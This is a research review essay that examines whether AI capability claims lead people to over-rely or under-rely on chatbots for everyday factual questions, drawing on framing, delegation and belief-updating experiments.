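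AI researchers often leave out human baselines. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that work with images and text, and found no human baseline in 52. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, under which developers would either give human results or explain their absence and justify another point of comparison. Neither paper deals with everyday facts, but the complaint about missing baselines readily applies there too.

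Adding a baseline doesn't necessarily settle the matter, because "human accuracy" can mean many things. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives an example from a famous image-recognition test. In 2015 researchers announced that their model had surpassed human performance, which they took to be an error rate of 5.1%. Another person who had labelled the images got 12% wrong, while the best human labeller got less than 1.3% wrong when the dog categories were left out.

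For a registration deadline, the human baseline could be a new resident's memory, the same resident with ten minutes and a search engine, or a county clerk, and the same chatbot would be rated differently against each. The useful baseline is whatever the person would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI's health comparison used physicians with unlimited time as its baseline, but few people can reach such a physician when a child has a fever at midnight.

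The other complaint is that the evidence is old. The often-repeated figure that AI search tools are wrong 60% of the time comes from a study by Columbia University's Tow Center, which Nolan (2025) reported on in March 2025 in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*. The tools tested are now out of date, and the task was unusual. Researchers gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles, as Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* explains. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often a current chatbot gets a tax limit wrong. But the test of voting questions before the 2026 midterms used that autumn's chatbots, so anyone who disputes its results needs a different objection.

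This view depends on chatbots answering a given question better than whatever people would realistically use instead. That is more plausible for a rumour about a foreign war than for a voting deadline, which an official page usually states correctly. The view would be weakened if people using ordinary search got more everyday high-stakes questions right than people using chatbots, or if chatbot users hardly ever rejected a right answer.

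### Inflated claims backfire

Capability claims could also reduce people's trust in chatbots. Chatbots make some mistakes that no competent person would, and people take these as signs of general incompetence. A bold claim makes such a mistake funnier and more likely to spread, as happened with GPT-5's maps. People who already distrust advertising may decide that the company is trying to hide a weak product.

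In an interview with Zaino (2025), *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raphaël Raux says that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". The same reasoning leads them to think much more of an AI when it solves a physics problem and much less of it when it misspells a word. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that making an AI seem human can backfire because it encourages people to judge its mistakes by human standards.

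Disappointment alone isn't enough to make the claim backfire, however. With the invented numbers for the woman with the tax question, a mistake on an easy question lowers the accuracy she expects from the chatbot by 9.9 percentage points if she has heard about the physics problem and by 8.6 points if she hasn't. She still expects higher accuracy if she has heard about it, at 87.8% compared with 80.9%. Her expectation would end up lower only if she treated the claim itself as a bad sign.

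When GPT-5 came out, Véliz told the BBC that AI systems had not been very profitable, that the industry feared its bubble might burst if it didn't keep up the hype, and that the launch might be "mostly marketing". A listener who agrees could reasonably take a bigger boast as a sign of a more worried company. The view depends most on the premise that people treat boasts this way. That premise would look doubtful if people who had heard a bold claim still trusted the chatbot at least as much as people who hadn't, after both groups saw the same mistakes.

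Even if these claims do backfire, that might not protect people from harmful errors. A chatbot that gives 30 February as a registration deadline loses trust but does no harm, because people can see that the date is impossible. In Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, a researcher asked ChatGPT how to invest a yearly allowance of £25,000 in an Isa, a British tax-free savings account. ChatGPT gave advice without pointing out that the allowance was £20,000. Someone who really believed the £25,000 figure would probably have trusted ChatGPT as much as before.

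### Which views can be true together

Over-reliance and backfire can come from the same inference. Dreyfuss and Raux model someone choosing whether to give an easy task and a hard task to a human or an AI. If the AI does better than the human at one task, the chooser infers that it has more ability and must be better at the other too. The model predicts that people who think this way settle on using AI for both tasks or neither, even when using it for only one would be best. A user who first hears about the physics problem may come to rely on AI for everything, while one who first sees a misspelt map may stop using it.

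Claims and convenience may explain reliance at different stages of use. If a chatbot's reputation matters mostly before people have used it, claims could affect newcomers a good deal but hardly affect existing users.

The view that people under-rely on chatbots is compatible with any of the other three, because it concerns which mistake does more harm, not what causes it. If a bold claim makes everyone more trusting, a wary user starts accepting right answers she used to reject, and a hasty user stops making the few checks he used to make. Whether the claim does good overall depends on how many people of each kind there are and how much harm their mistakes do. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes both kinds of user: people who overestimate a chatbot's understanding and rely on it for legal or mental health advice, and sceptics who ignore useful feedback from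 a language-learning tool. One person can also be both, such as someone who trusts a chatbot's dates too much and its explanation of a lab result too little.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), which is about using AI in public debate, warns against underclaiming as well as overclaiming, because underclaiming causes people to miss real benefits. Modest claims are therefore not automatically the safe choice for companies, since they could keep wary users away from answers that would have helped them.

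### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to four questions of fact.

| | Claims cause over-reliance | Convenience matters more | People under-rely | Claims backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people infer easy successes from hard ones? | Yes, even across subjects | Perhaps, with little effect | Either answer fits | Yes, and they infer weakness from easy mistakes |
| Does being told that an AI is capable change behaviour? | Yes, people rely on it more | Hardly | Either answer fits | Yes, people eventually rely on it less |
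| How accurate are everyday answers? | Less accurate than the claims suggest | Good enough to keep people coming back | Better than the realistic alternative | Good overall, with some silly mistakes |
| Do people check? | Less after hearing claims | Seldom, whatever they have heard | Often, or they avoid chatbots altogether | More after seeing a silly mistake |

People's beliefs about an AI's abilities don't determine whether they rely on it. They may assume that an AI that solves physics problems must know the tax rules but still check its answer, or they may distrust the company's claims and use the answer anyway. Accuracy matters to all four views, because even complete trust does little harm if the answers are nearly always right.

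## Whether people infer easy successes from hard ones

People judge an AI partly by how hard a task would be for a human. The best evidence for this comes from school mathematics. There is less evidence that people carry these judgments from one subject to another, and very little on whether news of a research result changes what they expect of an AI's answers about tax limits or voting deadlines.

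### The ability model

To model human projection, Dreyfuss and Raux borrow from item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized tests. It gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In one common form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

where a is ability and d is difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and approaches 100% as ability exceeds difficulty.

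Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be weak (ability 0) or strong (ability 3). On a hard question, with d = 2, the formula gives the weak AI a 12% chance of success and the strong AI 73%. A correct answer is about six times as likely from the strong AI, so seeing one raises the user's probability that the AI is strong from 50% to 86%. On an easy question, with d = −1, the weak AI would succeed 73% of the time and the strong AI 98%. The user's expected accuracy on easy questions therefore rises from 86% to 95%. A correct answer to an easy question would have raised it only to 87%.

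If the AI gets only 66% of easy questions right, the user now overestimates its accuracy on them by 29 percentage points. About 20 of those points were there before the user saw anything, and the hard success added only 9. A more impressive success wouldn't add much more. In this example, the able AI is never more than about 20 times as likely as the less able one to answer a question correctly, however hard it is, so the user's estimate of accuracy on easy questions stays below about 97%. The exact limit depends on allowing only two levels of ability, but anyone who starts at 86% can gain at most 14 points.

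The formula itself need not mislead anyone. The trouble starts when people put the wrong difficulty into it. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that people attribute to a task as a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose both kinds of question are equally hard for an AI of ability 3, at d = 2.34, so it gets 66% of each right. After seeing it succeed on one hard question, a user who projects fully (λ = 1) expects it to get 95% of the easy questions right. A user who projects halfway (λ = 0.5) expects 84%. A user who doesn't project at all (λ = 0) expects 59%, slightly below the true 66% because the user still isn't sure that the AI is able.

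Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works, so human performance is a natural first guess at how the AI will perform. Someone who ignored human performance and learned about each kind of task separately might make fewer systematic errors but take longer to discover what the AI is good for.

### Predictions about school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people was a poor guide to the AI's performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems, ranging from fourth grade to high school, from an international school test, the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly in August 2023, compared with 67% for the average person. It missed roughly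 a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, even among those nearly everyone solved.

The researchers then asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person had solved certain problems, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT had. Participants tried each problem themselves first and earned a small bonus for accurate predictions. The instructions never mentioned difficulty. On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Its real accuracy was about the same on both, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Predictions about people fell about twice as much, from 85% to 30%.

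In the second part, participants made a prediction about one problem, saw one result on another, and revised their prediction. A correct answer raised expectations more if the problem was hard, by an estimated 13 percentage points or so more for the hardest problems than for the easiest. A mistake on an easy problem lowered expectations by about 5 points more than a mistake on a hard one.

This doesn't show that people infer easy successes from hard ones, because participants made predictions only about hard problems. Dreyfuss and Raux chose hard problems because expectations for easy ones were already close to 100%. They acknowledge that participants may partly have reasoned from one hard problem to another like it, without thinking about general ability. The high expectations for easy problems also count against the view that claims of expert-level AI cause over-reliance, because if people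 already expect an AI to get nearly every easy question right, a claim can't raise that expectation much.

### Delegating easy and hard problems

Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people would learn to use an AI for some tasks and not others. Participants saw 60 problems one at a time, 30 easy and 30 hard, with a coloured border showing the type. They assigned each problem to a random human or to the AI, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose whether a human or the AI would do ten more problems of each type, for a larger bonus.

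About half the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" described in neutral language. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both the easy and the hard problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group did.

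| Choice | Easy problems solved, of 10 | Hard problems solved, of 10 | Total, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans for easy, AI for hard | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Humans for both | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |

Someone who used the AI for every problem would get 1.2 fewer correct answers than the best total, a loss of about 8%. Someone who never used it would get 4.3 fewer, so in this experiment avoiding the AI is by far the worse mistake. But someone with 19 easy problems and one hard one would lose 2.3 correct answers by giving them all to the AI and only 0.4 by never using it. With these success rates, using the AI for everything becomes the worse mistake once easy problems outnumber hard ones by more than about 3.6 to 1. Everyday facts are mostly easy in this sense, because a person who opens the right official page can usually read the answer there.

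The result comes from only 117 people, of whom about 20 in one group and 9 in the other chose the AI for everything. In an earlier sample of 309, people also did this less with the black box, but they did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants misjudged which problems humans found hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" or "high school" level for the second sample. People given the neutral description also expected less of the AI from the start, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

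The experiment also counts against the most extreme version of the theory. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, people who project fully never settle on using the AI for only one type of task, yet more than half the Morgan group did. Most of them seem to have learned where the AI was weak from sixty rounds of feedback, far more than people get on everyday facts.

### Mistakes that look stupid

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat or on the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but the second looks much more stupid.

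The researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. One group saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given, and the other saw equally useless answers that made less sense. After the useless answers, the second group's estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more than the first group's, and their trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to Dewey or to a list of parenting articles, 39% of the second group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the first. Only 1.3% of the second group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the first (about 15) used Dewey within three weeks.

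These results support part of the view that inflated claims backfire, since silly mistakes drove people away from a chatbot whose answers were mostly very useful. But no participant heard an inflated claim about Dewey, so the experiment can't show whether such claims make the loss of trust worse. The parents could also see that those mistakes were useless as answers, which they couldn't do with a believable but wrong drug dose.

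### From one subject to another

A claim that AI is expert at physics can affect trust in its voting information only if people think the two abilities go together. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* tested this kind of belief with 203 people, who answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose people and AI systems with similar accuracy on each topic, so any difference between the estimates for people and for AI came mainly from participants' beliefs about AI.

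Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. The two-thirds of participants who saw the real scores after each set still expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's. After the first round with a weak AI, for example, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount on all four topics, even though their estimates for mathematics and video games had been too low.

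They did distinguish somewhat between topics. A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single general ability. So people seem to think an AI's ability varies across topics, but less than a person's does.

Vafa and colleagues found that people were more cautious about generalizing. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw its response to a different question, and then estimated the chance again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that included law, business, school subjects and puzzles. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most pairs didn't change anyone's estimate. The researchers then trained a program to find pairs that would, so people changed their estimates more often in the full dataset than they would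 have with random pairs.

The program predicts that a wrong answer in chemistry is likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom does little for their confidence in the model's arithmetic. Across 10,000 random pairs, the predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. If that holds for claims, an advertised success will raise trust in the model on other subjects less than an embarrassing mistake will lower it.

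Dreyfuss and Raux think the two sets of findings are consistent, because people see mathematics and physics as more closely related than mathematics and literature. If so, projection occurs mainly within families of subjects. It isn't clear which family a voting deadline belongs to. Some people may group it with other facts that a computer can look up, and others with local knowledge.

Even inferences between related questions can be wrong. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Meta's Llama 2 correctly calculated an economic quantity but then failed at basic arithmetic. In another, it kept track of soccer players swapping positions but failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

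Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well their performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, for users willing to rely on an answer they think is at least 50% likely to be right. It scored lowest of the eight, at 0.379, for users who require 99%, like the taxpayer with a $300 penalty at stake. This is weak evidence that stronger models are worse for people with a lot to lose, because even the best model scored only 0.392 for the strict users, and the expectations came from the program rather than directly from people.

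A newer experiment measured how much confidence in an AI carries over between different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI to check grammar (where it was right 30% of the time), plan trips (60%) and answer questions about pictures (90%). When a participant's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

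Biswas and colleagues compare this with a rational user who judges each task afresh. That standard seems too strict, since the same AI did all three tasks and success at one is some evidence about the others. Their figure is more useful as a rough measure of how much confidence in an AI at one task carries over to others. If news of a research result raised someone's estimate of an AI's accuracy in mathematics by 15 points, their estimate for voting deadlines would rise by about 5 at the same rate. The effect of news could be smaller, because participants saw ten results per task along with the correct answers, and even then they changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory.

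### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that mistakes on easy tasks reduce reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard ones. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

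The average bid was 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The number of failures mattered more. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. But people's stated expectations of AI fell slightly further after easy failures than after hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that the pattern of errors may affect what people believe without changing what they will pay.

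The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, who bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Perhaps people who follow AI news have already learned to expect odd mistakes, in which case some coverage of AI may reduce projection.

The null result may not apply to everyday facts. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of failures easy to spot, whereas a user can't tell from two county deadlines which one a chatbot is likely to get wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use well if users can't locate its weak spots. A low bid in the study could also reflect participants' doubts about their own ability to write instructions for the tool.

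*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found projection in a different setting, when it asked people to predict which choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment concerned preferences, however, so it provides no direct evidence about factual accuracy. Researchers can make similar mistakes, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026). They may expect a model that can define a metaphor to recognize one in a text, as a person would, but models often pass one such test and fail the other.

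None of this work repeats Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment with a current chatbot. Anthis and colleagues controlled the AI's errors themselves, as did Biswas and colleagues. Their experiments were therefore well controlled, but they don't show what people now infer about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalize differently as they get to know language models better.

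Whether the inference is a mistake also depends on the model. GPT-3.5 failed a fifth of the easiest school problems, but a model that can do research-level mathematics probably gets nearly all of them right. A mother who reads that an AI has solved an open problem is probably right to let it check her son's fractions. Trusting it for the date of school enrolment is different, because that answer depends on whether the chatbot found the right district's current page. Only tests of everyday answers can show how often that trust is misplaced.

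### From single results to advertisements

Participants in these experiments saw individual results, whereas companies choose which results to announce. In the worked example, one hard success raised the probability that the AI was able from 50% to 86%. Now suppose a company tries 20 such problems and announces that its AI has solved one. A weak AI with a 12% chance of solving each problem would still solve at least one of the 20 about 92% of the time. A reader who knows only that at least one attempt succeeded should therefore raise the probability from 50% to just 52%, but a reader who doesn't think about the failures will raise it to 86%, as if the company had tried only one problem.

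Advertisements could also have a stronger effect than a single result, because they can make general claims about what an AI can do. People who see a correct chemistry answer still have to judge what else the AI can do, unless they already believe a claim like Altman's "PhD-level expert in any topic". The finding that people seldom generalize between random questions may therefore underestimate the effect of such a broad claim, though it applies better to news of a particular theorem. Experiments that vary how an AI is described are closer to advertising.

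A direct test would randomly assign regular chatbot users to read a real announcement of an AI's research success, a report that the same AI had solved a school problem, or an unrelated technology story. Everyone would then estimate the AI's accuracy on school mathematics, voting deadlines, tax limits and drug doses, and decide whether to pay a small cost to check its answers, some of them wrong. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect a 5-point difference reliably. If the research announcement raised estimates for deadlines and doses more than the school problem did, and people then accepted more wrong answers, this would show that generalizing from advertised successes makes people rely too much on chatbots for everyday facts. If only the mathematics estimates rose, this would show that such generalizing is not a cause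 of over-reliance.

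## Whether being told an AI is capable changes reliance on it

People usually learn from advertisements or news stories, rather than firsthand, that an AI can solve physics problems. Researchers study the effect of such descriptions with framing experiments, in which groups use or judge the same AI after hearing different things about it. Any difference between the groups, beyond chance, comes from the description. In the experiments so far, descriptions easily raised people's expectations, sometimes changed how much they said they trusted an AI, and seldom changed whether they followed its answers. The main exception is a plain accuracy figure, which raised agreement with the AI by only about five percentage points.

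### Expectations

Some companies market computer mice as "AI-assisted" when their only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. To test the effect of such a label on its own, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with the same ordinary office mouse in three rounds, describing it differently each time. In one round, they presented it as just a mouse. In another, students read in a pop-up window that predictive AI would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the remaining round, students rested their left hand on a sensor that supposedly let the AI adjust the cursor to their heart rate and sweat. The researchers also staged a small setup error to make the story more believable, and no student suspected a trick.

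Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do, from 1 to 7. They averaged 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the AI versions. Whichever description they were given, they missed between 8% and 9% of the targets and clicked equally fast. Their later ratings of effort and ease of use showed no reliable difference either, although some called the "predictive" mouse smoother or faster in interviews.

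A rise of two points out of seven is large, but the wording of the question encouraged it. Students rated how they would do "compared to the other configurations", one of which was a mouse with no help. The sensor story was far more elaborate than the other one but didn't raise expectations any further. If chatbots are similar, calling one an expert may produce most of the effect, and a stronger claim may add little.

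The unchanged performance is weaker evidence about chatbots, because a click hits or misses the target regardless of what the student believes. Belief can matter a great deal with a chatbot, because a user who expects it to give the right date may not check the official page. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment by Leffrang and Mueller that is closer to this situation. Calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it, but not whether they took its advice.

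### Stated trust

The best-known framing experiment with a chatbot varied what people were told about its motives. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), people talked for up to half an hour with a mental health chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. According to MIT News, 310 participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group was told that the chatbot had no motives, another that it was caring, and the third that it wanted to manipulate them into buying its service.

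Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that most people who expected a caring chatbot thought it was caring, but only 24% of those who expected a manipulative one thought it was malicious. People may therefore accept a flattering description of a chatbot more readily than a damning one. However, expecting a chatbot to be caring is different from expecting it to be competent. The participants also rated how trustworthy, empathetic and effective the chatbot seemed, and nobody counted how many wrong answers they accepted.

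The description also changed the conversations. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who thought the chatbot was caring became more positive towards it, and its replies became more positive in turn. This feedback loop did not appear with a simple rule-based chatbot. Something similar could happen with factual questions. A user who has heard that a chatbot is an expert might leave out her county or the tax year, and so get a worse answer than a warier user would. This is only a guess, but an experiment that gives everyone the same prepared answers could not detect such an effect.

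Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested the effect of describing an AI as competent. In July 2025, 1,502 US adults read conversations in which someone asked for health advice, for example whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. A third read that the advice came from a registered nurse, a third that it came from ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose AI not built for clinical use, and a third that it came from an "AI nurse" custom-trained on medical data.

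| Source of the advice | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the patient take it? (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |

Labeling the AI as medical did not make its advice more credible to participants. The researchers removed anyone who couldn't say where the advice came from, so the remaining participants had not overlooked the label. The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.46 for credibility, while accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12. This gap was wider for a question about chest pain than for one about eggs and cholesterol.

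Landrum and colleagues' result doesn't rule out an effect from claims of expertise, because they compared an unknown specialist with ChatGPT, a famous generalist. They suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from its reputation. They also suggest that people may already regard general-purpose AI as competent in most fields, including health. If so, years of capability claims could be one reason the label added nothing. An experiment that described ChatGPT itself in two different ways would separate these explanations. Their study also can't show whether a label makes people accept harmful advice, because even the surprising advice was accurate.

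Before chatbots were in wide use, researchers told participants in an online experiment on medical diagnosis that the AI outperforms the human doctor. This did not increase trust in the AI. Trust increased when participants could choose between the AI and a human doctor and were nudged towards the AI. People seem to have cared more about having a choice than about whether the AI or the doctor was better. The patients and diseases were hypothetical, but the claim closely resembles what OpenAI now reports about its health answers.

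*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which short videos had a small effect on trust. In November 2024, 470 US adults without special knowledge of AI watched either no video or one of three, each under five minutes long. The videos presented language models as machines with inner workings, as tools for getting things done, or as companions. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the "tool" video rated their trust in the models' output at 4.77, compared with 4.31 for those who saw the "companion" video. People who saw no video fell in between. The "tool" video is more like an advertisement than the "companion" video, because it described the tasks that language models are good for. It also made people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.39, compared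 with 4.70 without a video).

### Opinions and willingness to use AI

News reports that AI-heavy marketing puts consumers off are based on *Bragging About Valuable Resources?* by Vorobeva, Costa Pinto and colleagues (2025). The researchers analyzed more than 8,600 social media posts from Amazon, Google and Apple and ran three survey experiments with 700 consumers, according to Williams (2025), in *AI-focused marketing risks eroding trust, says new research*. When companies promoted the AI in their services, people thought the message was exaggerated and were less willing to deal with the AI. Promoting human staff had the opposite effect. People were most reluctant where customers expect personal attention, such as in healthcare and luxury shopping, or after a company had lost a parcel or a booking.

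This is the best evidence so far that people can take a boast as a sign of exaggeration, which is one premise of the view that inflated claims backfire. But the consumers were thinking about customer service, where they wanted sympathy as well as competence, and someone looking up the income limit for a tax credit doesn't need sympathy. The experiments also measured whether people were willing to deal with an AI, but a person put off by an advertisement may still believe whatever the chatbot says when she does use it.

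Critics of AI marketing often object to words that make software sound human. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that such words made little or no difference to people's views of AI. They studied 815 people in the US, most of whom read seven or eight pages of articles in one of two versions. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible for harm done by AI and whether AI will match human doctors within 10 to 20 years.

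A further group read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI, and their opinions changed substantially. This makes the other result more convincing, because it shows that less than an hour of reading can change people's minds about AI. It also suggests that a text's claims matter more than whether its verbs sound human. "PhD-level expert in any topic" is a claim, so the experiment doesn't show that statements like Altman's are harmless. It does weaken the argument that a word like "reasoning" misleads readers by itself, though Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI in society and didn't test whether readers would believe an AI's answers.

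### Agreement with the AI

The strongest evidence that a claim can change behaviour comes from an experiment that used plain statements of accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about a couple, guessed whether one of them wanted to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their guess. In the instructions, some participants read that researchers had evaluated the model on a large set of such dates and "its accuracy was" 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. Others saw no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were right.

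Yin and colleagues had built four models that really had the stated accuracies, and chose 40 dates on which all four made the same predictions. This let them vary the claim without lying or changing the AI's behaviour. Their participants were therefore in a very similar position to someone who hears a true claim about a chatbot.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people's final answers agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, but one of 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%. If that increase applied equally to right and wrong predictions, and 80 out of 100 predictions were right, a participant who saw the high figure would accept four more right predictions and one more wrong one. This would do more harm than good only if accepting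 a wrong answer were more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it easily could be with a drug dose.

The same numbers also support the view that people rely on AI too little, since people who had read that the model was right 95% of the time still overruled it in one case out of five. He and colleagues suspected that many people don't fully understand what an accuracy figure means, so they tested whether analogies to more familiar things would help. In their experiment, 281 people predicted the outcomes of loan applications with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The analogies slightly improved some ratings of trust but didn't help people rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong. A second experiment with 248 people had the same result. The researchers think the problem is more likely that people overestimate their own skill at the task.

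Most people have opinions about who will like whom on a date, and these opinions compete with the AI's. Someone looking up a registration deadline usually has no such opinion, so she may give more weight to the chatbot's reputation than the speed dating participants gave to the accuracy figure. But that figure described the task the participants were doing, whereas an announcement about physics describes a different one. If about a third of people's confidence carries over between tasks, as Biswas and colleagues found, a five-point effect would shrink to less than two points.

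Chen and colleagues came closest to testing everyday facts. In August 2025 they showed their videos to a new sample of 604 people, a quarter of whom again saw no video. Everyone also answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Each question came with a paragraph from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the paragraphs with right answers, and half of those with wrong answers, contained a contradiction. In one, scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal was first described as possible and later as completely banned.

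| Video | Answers that agreed with Theta's |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Language models as machines | 75.1% |
| Language models as tools | 74.4% |
| Language models as companions | 76.6% |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Across all the groups, people accepted about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, so they were no better at spotting errors than if they had guessed. They did notice contradictions, agreeing 85% of the time when a paragraph was consistent and 62% when it wasn't. Among people who had seen the "machine" video, agreement with inconsistent paragraphs was lower still, at 57%. A message about AI can therefore make people read more critically, but it helped only with errors that were visible in the text.

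The result counts against the idea that any favourable message makes people more gullible, but it doesn't rule out an effect of capability claims. None of the videos called language models experts or said how often they are right. The estimate for each group is uncertain by about five points either way, so the experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one in the speed dating task. Chen and colleagues also didn't test separately whether the videos changed how often people accepted wrong answers. Finally, getting the scuba question wrong didn't have everyday consequences for participants, such as a missed deadline.

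### Whether experience corrects expectations

Inflated expectations do little lasting harm if people soon correct them. Yin and colleagues summarize two well-known findings that seem to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it predicts better than humans do, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found what is known as algorithm appreciation. People trusted predictions, such as which songs would become popular, more when they thought the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own prediction.

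The findings are consistent with each other if people trust algorithms at first and lose that trust when they see one fail. But their initial trust varies with the task. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by an AI and 40% for one by a human provider.

Halfway through the speed dating experiment, a screen told participants how many dates they and the model had predicted correctly so far. After that, the advertised accuracy still affected how often people followed the model, but less than before. Yin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with dates that were easier or harder for the model to predict. The advertised accuracy made almost no difference after participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time, but it still mattered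 after they learned that the model had been right every time.

These results offer limited support for the view that inflated claims backfire. People who had read that the model was 95% accurate, and then saw it do little better than chance, ended up trusting it about as much as people who had read a lower figure. In an exploratory analysis, however, people generally trusted the model more after learning that it had done better than they had, except when it had fallen far short of its advertised accuracy. An inflated claim may therefore reduce the trust a model would otherwise gain by outperforming people.

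Participants never found out which of the model's predictions were wrong, so without the totals on the screen they would have had little reason to change their minds. He and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues, which found that people who get little feedback of this kind judge a model by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. Someone might, for example, try out a chatbot on her own hobby, find that its answers match what she knows, and then believe its answers about her taxes.

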